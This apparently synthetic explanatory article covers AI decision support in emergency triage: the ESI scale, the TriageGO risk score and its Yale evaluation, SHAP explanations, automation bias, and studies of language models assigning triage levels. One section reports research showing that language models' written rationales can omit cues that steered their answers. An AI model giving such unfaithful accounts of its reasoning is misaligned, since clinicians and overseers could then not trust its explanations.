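# Human oversight of AI triage in emergency care and the rules on explaining risk scores

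## How emergency triage works and where AI enters it

Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments depend on it because patients often arrive faster than staff can treat them, and treating them in order of arrival would make someone with a stroke wait behind someone who came in earlier with a sprained ankle. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports more than 143 million emergency visits in the United States in 2018. A nurse normally triages patients soon after they arrive, based on little more than a short conversation and a few measurements.

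Some hospitals now give triage nurses software that suggests how urgent each case is, and patients can get similar advice directly. Software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient is called clinical decision support. Its use in triage raises the questions of how a busy nurse can supervise suggestions that may be wrong and how much the nurse or the patient can learn about the reasons behind them. Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules on both.

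### From the door to a triage level

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (needs no tests or procedures). Two emergency physicians devised it in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association has owned it since 2019. In one of the ESI handbook's worked cases, a 28-year-old woman has pain across her abdomen. The triage nurse asks about the pain and her medical history, learns that her last period was eight weeks ago, and works through four questions in a fixed order.

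A triage nurse first checks whether a woman with abdominal pain needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. She does not, so she is not level 1. She would be level 2 if she were at high risk, meaning likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. If the nurse thinks she is not at high risk, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource she will use before doctors can decide where she goes next. A blood test and an X-ray count as two resources, two blood tests count as one, and a physical examination or a tablet counts as none. Patients who need two or more get level 3, those who need one get level 4, and the rest get level 5. Abdominal pain like hers usually calls for laboratory tests and a scan, so she is level 3.

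The last question concerns vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the triage level. The patient's heart rate is 120, she takes 22 breaths a minute, and her blood pressure is low at 92/50. The nurse moves her up to level 2 because she could be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb). The handbook also lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as a high-risk situation, so a nurse who suspected one from the date of the patient's last period would have assigned level 2 two steps earlier. Checking vital signs can catch cases that nurses miss at that earlier step, where their accuracy is about 43%, according to research the association cites.

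For a level 2 patient the nurse usually alerts the treatment area at once, while a level 3 patient can expect to wait. The ESI has no target times for how long, unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales. The triage assessment itself took 2.4 minutes on average, and never more than five, in *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

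### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning more. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments run by the health system Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, a total of 32.2%.

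That count is harsh because the researchers judged each level in hindsight, from the care the patient went on to receive, which no nurse can know during triage. They treated any level 2 or 3 visit that used fewer than two kinds of resource as over-triage. A suicidal patient who saw only a psychiatrist would therefore count as over-triaged, even though the ESI places such patients at level 2. The researchers also made a narrower count of errors they considered meaningful, such as assigning level 2 or 3 to a patient who turned out to need no resources. Those errors occurred in about 8% of visits.

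Under-triage harms patients by delaying their care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, the same group (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) found that nurses under-triaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. Under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer for an order for blood pressure medication. Those with a tear in the aorta waited 18 minutes longer for an order for a similar drug and stayed 64 minutes longer in the department before leaving for definitive treatment. Under-triaged patients with a major heart attack waited almost no longer than other heart attack patients. Nurses in these departments run a heart tracing within minutes on anyone who might be having a heart attack, and this routine seems to have mattered more for those patients than their triage level.

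Over-triage harms other patients by giving a bed and a clinician's attention to someone who could have waited, and by adding to the crowding that makes triage necessary.

### Risk scores and language models

A risk score is a number or category that represents a patient's estimated probability of a bad outcome, such as death or admission to intensive care. To build one, developers train a machine-learning model on the records of many past visits whose outcomes they know. The model then uses a new patient's recorded data (age, heart rate, blood pressure, main complaint) to calculate a probability. The hospital can group patients by this probability, a practice called risk stratification. Triage nurses in three emergency departments have worked with such a score. It does not account for information that nobody entered in the fields it uses.

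A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read notes, hold a conversation and write a recommendation with reasons. It can use a remark about a late period, which a score based only on vital signs would leave out. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes an LLM system built in Hong Kong. The system condenses the nurse's free-text note, selects up to two relevant sections of the local triage guideline, and looks up similar patients among 3,000 past visits. It then returns a triage category with a written rationale and a confidence label of high, medium or low. Each case takes about a minute, which is significant when an assessment lasts only two or three minutes. Other language models question the patient in place of the nurse, so they have only what the patient thinks to mention,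 and no nurse is there to measure vital signs such as pulse.

Testing either kind of software requires a standard for the right triage level, and no very good one exists. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared language models' triage levels with those nurses had given to children, and they acknowledge that the nurse's level is not a perfect standard. A model that matched nurses exactly would also repeat their mistakes. The usual alternative is to judge by what happened to the patient afterwards, using early death or intensive care as a proxy for "critical".

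### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity is the share of critical patients whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 visits are critical, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
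| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 16 critical patients, misses 4 and raises 98 false alarms. Only 14% of its alarms are right (16 of 114) because critical patients are so rare, even though both percentages seemed high. The example is plausible, since 1.3% of patients in the Kaiser Permanente departments went to intensive care.

Nurses working without AI also raise many false alarms for each patient they correctly identify. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled the published studies and found that a high-urgency ESI level identified patients bound for intensive care with a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 81.7%. At those rates, nurses would again find 16 patients in the same 1,000 visits, but with about 180 false alarms. Sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100% in individual studies.

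A hospital can catch more critical patients by lowering the cut-off score that triggers an alarm, but this also produces more false alarms. Developers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In a systematic review, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI triage in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. They caution that this does not establish that the models beat ordinary triage at the cut-offs a hospital would use, and that many studies report too little about calibration.

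Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, sometimes only for one group. The ESI assigns levels instead of probabilities, but a similar problem arises when the same level carries different risks for different groups. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) analyzed 418,025 emergency stays at one US center and found that patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of patients aged 18 to 64 at the same levels. A nurse who assumes that level 3 carries the same risk at every age will underestimate the danger to the oldest patients.

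### Three kinds of explanation

A nurse who disagrees with a tool, or a patient assessed with it, may want to know why it gave a particular answer. They may get any of three quite different things in response.

A model description covers how a tool was built, on which data, and how well it performs. It can help a hospital decide whether to trust a score with its elderly patients. Because the description is the same for every patient, it contains nothing about the woman with abdominal pain.

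A patient-level explanation shows which facts about a patient moved the score or recommendation. For her, it might show that a fast heart rate and low blood pressure raised the risk estimate and that her age lowered it. Limongi (2026), in the nursing editorial *Deciding with the machine*, argues that an alert should display the variables behind it and the model's degree of uncertainty, so that the nurse can exercise judgment rather than simply obey or ignore it. The explanation also helps the nurse check the score. If the heart rate of 120 was a typing error, the nurse can see how much it affected the score.

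A generated rationale is the set of reasons a language model writes beside its recommendation. It might mention a possible ectopic pregnancy with signs of blood loss, and it would read much like a colleague's explanation, but it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers steered a model's answers with cues that its explanations never mentioned. It also describes a clinical test by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed written reasoning steps one at a time and found that only about 10% of them individually affected the answer. That may understate the steps' role, since a model can state the same fact in several of them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations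 than incorrect ones.

Researchers dispute how to measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one common test, they tell the model that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the professor in cases where it switches to that answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the professor, so this test can mislead. Its experiments used small models and general multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about triage. For now, a nurse does best to treat a generated rationale as an argument to check against the patient's condition, not as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

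### Who decides, and who checks

Hospitals and developers can place a clinician at several different points around a triage tool, or at none.

- The nurse assigns a level first and then sees the tool's. The nurse's judgment stays independent, and a disagreement prompts a second look. Wong and Wong propose a role of this sort for their system, which would flag cases where its category and the nurse's differ.
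- The nurse sees the tool's suggestion while deciding. This saves a step, but afterwards nobody can tell what the nurse would have thought without it.
- The tool's level stands unless the nurse overrides it, an override being a clinician's decision to depart from the tool's recommendation. On a crowded night, doing nothing means agreeing.
- The tool's level takes effect and staff audit a sample of cases later. An audit can expose a pattern of errors, though too late for the patients in the sample.
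- No clinician takes part, and the patient alone decides what to do with the advice.

When a clinician takes part in triage, their oversight is a safeguard only if they notice when the tool is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it does not flag, makes this harder. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the 1990s, distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a bad instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of six unflagged events, against 0.2 for students without one. They also followed 3.9 of six false prompts, even though they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. The aided students still did better over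 the whole session, because the aid was usually right. Later experiments have tested clinicians in much the same situation.

Omission errors are harder to guard against in triage because nothing appears on the screen for the nurse to question. Limongi describes a novice nurse who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes that clinicians take a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance, more readily the more they trust the system. With the tool in the example, that reassurance would be justified for 882 of the 886 unflagged patients, so a nurse would learn to rely on it. False alarms can have the opposite effect. When six alarms in seven are wrong, nurses can start to dismiss them by reflex, which is known as alert fatigue, and may then dismiss the correct one too.

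## A risk score used by triage nurses in three emergency departments

TriageGO is a machine-learning tool, not a language model. It estimates a patient's risk from recorded data and suggests an ESI level to the triage nurse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins first developed it as "e-triage". *Machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that they wanted to spread patients more evenly across the ESI levels, because more than half of US emergency patients are assigned to level 3, where waits are long. Hinson (2023), one of the developers, writes that the Johns Hopkins department replaced the ordinary ESI with the tool in 2017.

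Scott Levin, another developer of the tool, co-founded a company around it, which the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter bought in 2022, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Radiometer, which like Beckman Coulter belongs to the Danaher group, now markets TriageGO. The best evidence on the tool comes from three emergency departments of Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, where nurses began using it in 2021.

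### From recorded data to a suggested level

A model fitted to each hospital estimates the probability of three outcomes from the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, five vital signs and the active medical problems in their record (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, 2026).

- Critical care means that the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care.
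- Emergency surgery means an operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next.
- Hospital admission means any admission, including to an ordinary ward.

The model is a random forest, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the Yale study. A random forest combines the estimates of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past visits. Each tree arrives at its estimate by putting a patient through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value.

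The tool then converts the three probabilities into one level. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Beckman Coulter's white paper *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED* (2023) illustrates this conversion but leaves out the thresholds "for proprietary reasons", so an outsider cannot work out how close a patient came to the next level.

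The tool could well suggest level 2 for the woman with abdominal pain from the ESI handbook. Its inputs include her heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure, and an operation for a ruptured ectopic pregnancy would count as emergency surgery. Her late period, the nurse's earliest clue, is not an input.

The suggested levels also differ slightly in meaning from ESI levels. Under the ESI, a healthy young man who needs an X-ray and stitches is level 3, because he will use two resources. He is very unlikely to be admitted, so TriageGO would probably suggest level 4 or 5. Sophia Henry, a nurse coordinator at Johns Hopkins, says in the white paper that nurses there now think about how likely a patient is to be admitted instead of how much work the patient will require.

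The white paper shows a "targeted acuity distribution" for the tool, with fewer patients in level 3 than nurses had placed there under the ESI. When level 3 shrinks after a hospital adopts the tool, this confirms that nurses are following suggestions designed to have that effect. It does not by itself show that the new levels are more accurate.

### What the nurse sees, and when

The nurse questions the patient, measures the vital signs and enters the findings in the electronic record. Within seconds, a suggested level appears where the nurse enters the triage level, with brief reasons beside it. The nurse then assigns a level, which may differ from the suggestion. Nurses at Yale also had to indicate whether they agreed. According to the white paper, a nurse who disagrees can type in why, and the company uses this feedback to improve the tool. The examining professional is responsible for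 the final level and must treat clinical judgment as the primary factor, according to Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025).

The reasons on the screen are a patient-level explanation, which the software computes with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and turns into plain language. SHAP divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the model's average prediction among the patient's recorded facts. The effect of one fact can depend on the others, so SHAP averages each fact's contribution over every possible order of adding the facts.

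Suppose the average risk of critical care is 2% and only two facts matter. A fast heart rate alone raises the estimate to 5%, low blood pressure alone raises it to 6%, and the two together raise it to 12%. Heart rate adds 3 percentage points if it is counted first and 6 if it is counted second, an average of 4.5. Blood pressure adds 4 or 7, an average of 5.5. These averages are the two contributions, and they sum to 10 points, the gap between 2% and 12%. A real model has many more inputs, but the same principle applies.

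These reasons are more closely tied to the model than a rationale generated by a language model, because a fixed calculation produces them from the model's own predictions. However, they cannot reveal that something important is missing, because a fact that nobody entered does not appear among them. They also do not show that the estimated risk is correct.

The suggestion appears after the nurse has examined the patient but before the nurse has committed to a triage level. This weakens oversight, because a nurse whose level matches the suggestion may not have reached it independently. The white paper reports that nurses rating the same patient agreed 70% to 85% of the time with TriageGO, compared with less than 60% in a multinational study of the ESI. Nurses who see the same suggestion will tend to agree with one another whether or not it is right, so the higher figure is weak evidence of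 better judgment.

### Before and after at Yale

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared the 180 days before each of the three departments adopted the tool with the 180 days after. Their main measure of accuracy was the share of critical-care patients whom nurses placed in level 1 or 2.

| | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
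|---|---|---|
| All patients in level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients in level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients in level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |

Together, the first and last rows show that nurses placed a smaller share of all patients in the top two levels in the later period but identified a larger share of the critical ones, so the gain did not come from rating more people as urgent. This is consistent with better sorting, but it could also happen if the critical patients in the later period were more obviously ill.

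The improvement is modest. Nurses placed about 17 of every 100 critical-care patients too low after the change, compared with 21 before. The later share placed high enough, 83.1%, is close to Wandl and colleagues' pooled 81.5% for the ordinary ESI, although their outcome was intensive care alone. The three departments may have moved from slightly below a typical result to slightly above it.

Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. Jikguard reports that the most urgent patients left for critical care more than two hours sooner. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a webinar advertisement, cites a 33% reduction in the time to initial care. It also advertises the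 "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients", which overstates the finding because no patient was reclassified. The 18.7% is the relative fall in the share of patients at level 3 between two different groups.

The safety of the larger low-urgency group should be tested separately. The study's main measure counts a critically ill patient as a miss equally in level 3 or level 5, but a patient in level 5 may be sent to a fast-track area for minor problems. Hinson writes that the Johns Hopkins department used levels 4 and 5 more often without increasing the risk to those patients. That is reassuring, but Hinson is a developer of the tool, and the finding comes from a different hospital.

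### How much of the change belongs to the tool

The before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of TriageGO from the effects of other changes, because it included no similar department without the tool over the same months. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected the results.

The adoption dates make this a serious concern. The departments adopted the tool between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. For a department that started on either of those dates, the "before" period includes a whole winter and the "after" period includes none. Winter brings more respiratory illness and fuller wards, and patients wait longer in the emergency department when the wards have no beds. For a department that started in May 2021, that winter was also one of the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. Statistical adjustment can reduce these distortions only to the extent that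 the recorded data capture them.

The departments started using the tool at different times, so a single event, such as a change of management in one month, is unlikely to explain improvements that also began at different times. The staggered start does much less to rule out a seasonal pattern that repeats each year. Introducing the tool also involves training and attention from managers, which might lead nurses to triage more carefully for a while, whatever score they see. A trial that randomly assigned some departments or weeks to work without the tool would address most of these doubts.

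The study also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it cannot show that better triage levels led to fewer deaths or better recoveries.

Commercial interests are a further reason to want independent replication, because the people who know the tool best also gain if hospitals buy it. Hinson, a coauthor of the Yale study, is employed by Danaher's diagnostics business and is entitled to royalties on the technology, and Taylor has reported research funding from Beckman Coulter. These interests do not show that the results are wrong.

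### What the tool is worth to a hospital

The 2026 economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues is based on the same comparison, so it has the same uncertainties. Excluding patients who left before their care was complete, the researchers counted 81,464 visits before the change and 89,259 after, a rise of 9.6%. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Whether most of that was profit depends on the cost of treating each additional patient.

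The researchers estimated costs instead of measuring them. They assumed that the departments' operating margin (the difference between revenue and cost) was originally 5.8% of revenue, which implies a cost of about $1,600 per visit. They then estimated the later costs in two ways.

The researchers estimated costs from the hospital's point of view. They treated 70% of costs as fixed, because a department must keep staff and equipment ready around the clock regardless of how many patients come. Another 20% (supplies and drugs) rises with the number of patients, and 10% (overtime and contract labor) rises with the hours of care. On these assumptions, the extra patients added $2.9 million in costs, and the margin grew by $12.6 million.

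The second method, which the researchers call the public policy perspective, spreads all costs over all visits, so costs rise in proportion to visits. Under this method, costs rose by $14.5 million and the margin by only $0.9 million. The researchers describe the method as a constant cost per visit, but they calculated the figures by holding costs at 94.2% of revenue. Revenue per visit also rose slightly, so a constant cost of about $1,600 per visit would increase the margin by roughly $3 million. The difference between the methods is large either way.

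The hospital method is the more realistic guide to a manager's decision over a year or two, when the building and most of the staff are already paid for. It becomes less realistic as a department fills up, because more patients eventually require more rooms and nurses. The extra revenue comes from insurers and patients, so a gain for the hospital is not necessarily a saving for the health system.

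Both results depend on attributing all 7,795 additional visits to the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the measured change in efficiency. If each patient stays 5% less time, the same space can hold about 5% more patients, yet the number of visits rose by almost twice that, so some of the increase must have had another source. In the evaluation's calculations for a crowded department, a 5% gain in efficiency would justify spending up to $66.02 per visit on the tool under the hospital method. That is about $5.6 million across these three departments, less than half of the headline figure. Under the public policy method, the same gain would justify only $4.69 per visit.

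In a department with no patients waiting to fill the freed space, the limit under the hospital method falls to $8.00 per visit, and even that applies only if managers cut overtime and contract work. Under the public policy method, any price would be a loss.

### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement rates generally outperformed the tool alone, while those with low rates did worse than the tool in every comparison.

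A nurse who accepted every suggestion would perform exactly as well as the tool, so any difference between the two must come from overrides, provided that the researchers scored both on the same patients. The high-agreement nurses rarely overrode the tool, and their overrides improved results on balance. The low-agreement nurses overrode it often and, judged by the study's outcomes, did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion.

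This does not mean that a hospital should press nurses to agree with the tool more often. The nurses' own decisions determined which group they were in, and the researchers point out that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen" regardless of the tool. A skilled nurse will often choose the same triage level as a good tool and will also recognize its occasional mistakes. Telling a less skilled nurse to agree more often would prevent some bad overrides, but it would not give the nurse the judgment needed to make good ones, and it could encourage automation bias.

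The comparison also favors the tool because the researchers judged nurses on critical care, surgery and admission, the same outcomes its developers built it to predict. If a nurse overrides the tool because a patient is in severe pain, the study may count that as a false alarm even if the nurse followed the ESI correctly.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping human decision-making is critical and that nurses and AI can do better together. Evidence from another hospital system is less encouraging. Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients would be admitted. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. However, the study combined predictions about every patient, whereas a nurse using TriageGO can choose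 to intervene only when something looks wrong. That nurse may still catch a rare, dangerous error, even if nurses add little to the average prediction.

### When the safeguard has biases of its own

Leaving the final decision to the nurse protects patients only if the nurse's corrections are accurate and fair, and a 2026 study gives reason to doubt that they are fair. Among children who came to emergency departments with behavioral health problems, staff were more likely to underestimate how urgently Hispanic and Black children, and those from Spanish-speaking families, needed care, according to *Not all kids are triaged equally*, a summary from PECARN, a US research network for pediatric emergency care.

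*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that Black and Hispanic patients receive less urgent ESI levels than White patients with the same main complaint, but that unequal access to health care confounds the comparison. For example, people without a regular doctor may bring milder problems to the emergency department. A less urgent level would then be appropriate for some of them, and it is hard to tell from the records alone whether a level reflects a milder problem or prejudice.

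An algorithm might reduce the problem, since it applies the same calculation to everyone and TriageGO does not use race as an input. Hinson argues that most algorithmic bias comes from the data people have created, and that developers can use the same methods to find and correct it. At Yale, more older patients moved into the urgent levels and more younger ones into the low levels. Nguyen's finding that ESI levels understate the danger to the oldest patients suggests that this shift was needed.

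The outcomes that train the model are partly human decisions. If doctors have been less willing to admit one group of patients to hospital, the model will predict a lower probability of admission for those patients and suggest less urgent triage levels for them, even if race is left out of the inputs.

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined the tool's effect on equity using data from Yale. According to the webinar advertisement, the study found more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups". Two employees of the vendor led the data analysis, so this result also needs independent confirmation.

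Hospitals should therefore check overrides as closely as they check the algorithm. With TriageGO, they can do this by comparing the tool's suggestion, the nurse's final level and the patient's outcome. If the tool suggests level 2 equally often for two groups of equally ill patients, but nurses lower the level more often for one group, the disparity arises in the nurses' review, which is meant to protect patients. This disparity would not be visible in an overall agreement rate.

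## Language models tested on real emergency records

Language models can use details in a nurse's notes that TriageGO ignores, but most of the evidence on how well they triage comes from records of completed emergency visits. The results range from better than experienced physicians to barely better than chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in the task, the information the models received, and whose judgment researchers counted as correct.

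### Diagnoses for 76 patients at Beth Israel

The strongest result for a language model comes from a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients. The model and the physicians read the same text, containing the information available at each of three points: triage, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. They listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point.

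Two other physicians scored every list against the patient's final diagnosis without knowing who or what had written the list. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain that, to hide each list's source, they used software to put all the lists into one format and spell out abbreviations. When asked to guess the source, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

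| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model led the better physician by nine patients (51 to 42). By admission, when much more was known, the lead shrank to two. The scoring also involved a good deal of judgment, since the two scorers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

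A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a correct triage level. A list that ranked a ruptured ectopic pregnancy fifth, below four harmless conditions, would count as correct here, even if a nurse who trusted the order let the patient wait. A nurse can also correctly assign level 2 because of dangerous vital signs without knowing their cause. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern triage and immediate treatment more than diagnosis, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. They came closer to testing triage in a separate test on 18 teaching cases, where they counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses on each list. A preview version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than physicians did.

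The choice of doctors and patients also favored the model somewhat. Both physicians were internists, who mostly treat patients after admission, and emergency physicians might have done better with the sparse information at triage. The hospital later admitted every patient, so the test included nobody with a minor problem whom a triage nurse should recognize as safe to wait. The triage text also contained the nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and urgency level, so the model was adding to a nurse's assessment rather than replacing it.

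In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study does not analyze which patients the model gets wrong. Its errors might fall mainly on older people or on patients who do not speak English, and a good average result would hide this.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the study probably understates what newer models can do. Models had already been improving quickly. Earlier that year, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* that GPT-4-turbo was 8% less accurate on average than a resident physician at deciding on admission, imaging and antibiotics from emergency notes. However, a higher diagnostic score would not show how well a model assigns urgency.

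### Agreement on urgency levels

Other researchers ask models directly for a triage level and compare it with a reference level. Their usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of one level counts 1, a difference of two levels counts 4, and so on. The researchers compare the average penalty with the one they would expect if they shuffled the model's levels at random among the patients:

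kappa = 1 − (observed average penalty ÷ average penalty after shuffling)

If the observed penalty is 0.4 and the shuffled one is 0.8, kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa treats a triage level that is too low the same as one that is too high, so it doesn't measure how often a model under-triages. It also depends on the mix of patients, which makes small differences between studies hard to interpret.

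Results vary widely across four studies from 2026. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues) used records from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues) used adult walk-in visits to a German hospital. Wong and Wong tested their Hong Kong system, which looks up guideline sections and past cases, on a much smaller sample. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou) tested newer models on simulated conversations built from real emergency records.

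| Study | Cases | Source of the reference level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 | 25 emergency physicians on duty | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Benning and colleagues | 16,107 | Triage nurses on duty | 0.18 to 0.75 |
| Wong and Wong | 236 | Later consensus of senior nurses | 0.90 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,041 (simulated) | Level in the original record | 0.05 to 0.52 |

The Greek study's setup is similar to staff pasting cases into ordinary chatbots. The researchers gave seven models the same prompt through their public interfaces, without adapting any of them to triage. The physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only age, symptoms and whatever measurements someone had recorded. DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 had almost identical kappas (0.467 and 0.465), but DeepSeek chose the same triage level as the physician in 59% of cases and Gemini in only 44%. DeepSeek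 also gave unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that does not exist, in nearly 10% of cases. The researchers left those cases out of its score, although a hospital would still have to triage those patients.

All seven models over-triaged on average, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level. A model that rates most patients slightly too high can still miss many of the sick ones. GPT-5 in its faster "Instant" mode over-triaged least on average and had the lowest kappa. When Nedos and colleagues asked it which patients needed admission, it identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians would admit. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about three quarters. It was good at sending patients with eye or ear problems to the right clinic but poor at recognizing who belonged in the shock room, a decision that depends on severity rather than the affected part of the body.

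In the German study, the only approach to exceed moderate agreement was a prompt that took the model through the triage steps in order. Benning and colleagues conclude that this structure appears to matter more than the size or design of the model. They also found that the models were systematically overconfident, with an average gap of 10 to 36 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. When the researchers repeated cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them. Both problems would make supervision harder, because a nurse could get a different answer by asking again, and the model's confidence would be a poor guide to which answer to believe.

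The Hong Kong system did much better. It reached a kappa of 0.90, about the same as the agreement between the senior nurses (0.89). Looking up guidelines and past cases mainly reduced over-triage, from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%. Under-triage was already rare and fell from four of the 236 patients to three. Wong and Wong merged the five triage categories into three bands for this comparison, so these figures exclude confusion between the top two categories and between the bottom two. With only three under-triaged patients, the true rate of under-triage could easily be twice the observed 1.3%.

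The lookup step explains only part of the difference from the other studies. In Hong Kong, DeepSeek-V3 reached a kappa of 0.80 without that step, while the closely related DeepSeek v3.1 reached 0.47 in Thessaloniki. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the notes, prompts and reference levels. A hospital therefore cannot use a published kappa to predict how the same model will perform on its own nurses' notes.

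### Under-triage by newer models

The models tested on the ELICITED benchmark include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both from mid-2026. The researchers built each conversation by having one language model play the clinician, with access to the vital signs, and another play the patient, who could reveal only facts from the real record. The tested models then read the finished conversation and assigned an ESI level.

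Claude Fable 5 had the highest kappa (0.517) but under-triaged 41.3% of patients, giving them a less urgent level than the one in the record. GPT-5.6 had a kappa of 0.400 and under-triaged 37.3%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had the lowest under-triage rate (33.7%) but a kappa of only 0.298. A hospital that chose among these models by kappa alone would pick one that under-triaged more patients than some of the others.

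These rates are not comparable with the 3.3% for Kaiser Permanente nurses, because ELICITED counts any level less urgent than the recorded one as under-triage, whatever care the patient went on to need. The simulated conversations also leave out much of what a nurse sees, such as a patient who is gray and struggling to sit up. Still, the models in Thessaloniki tended to over-triage, while these under-triaged more than a third of patients, so a supervising nurse cannot assume that a language model will err on the side of caution.

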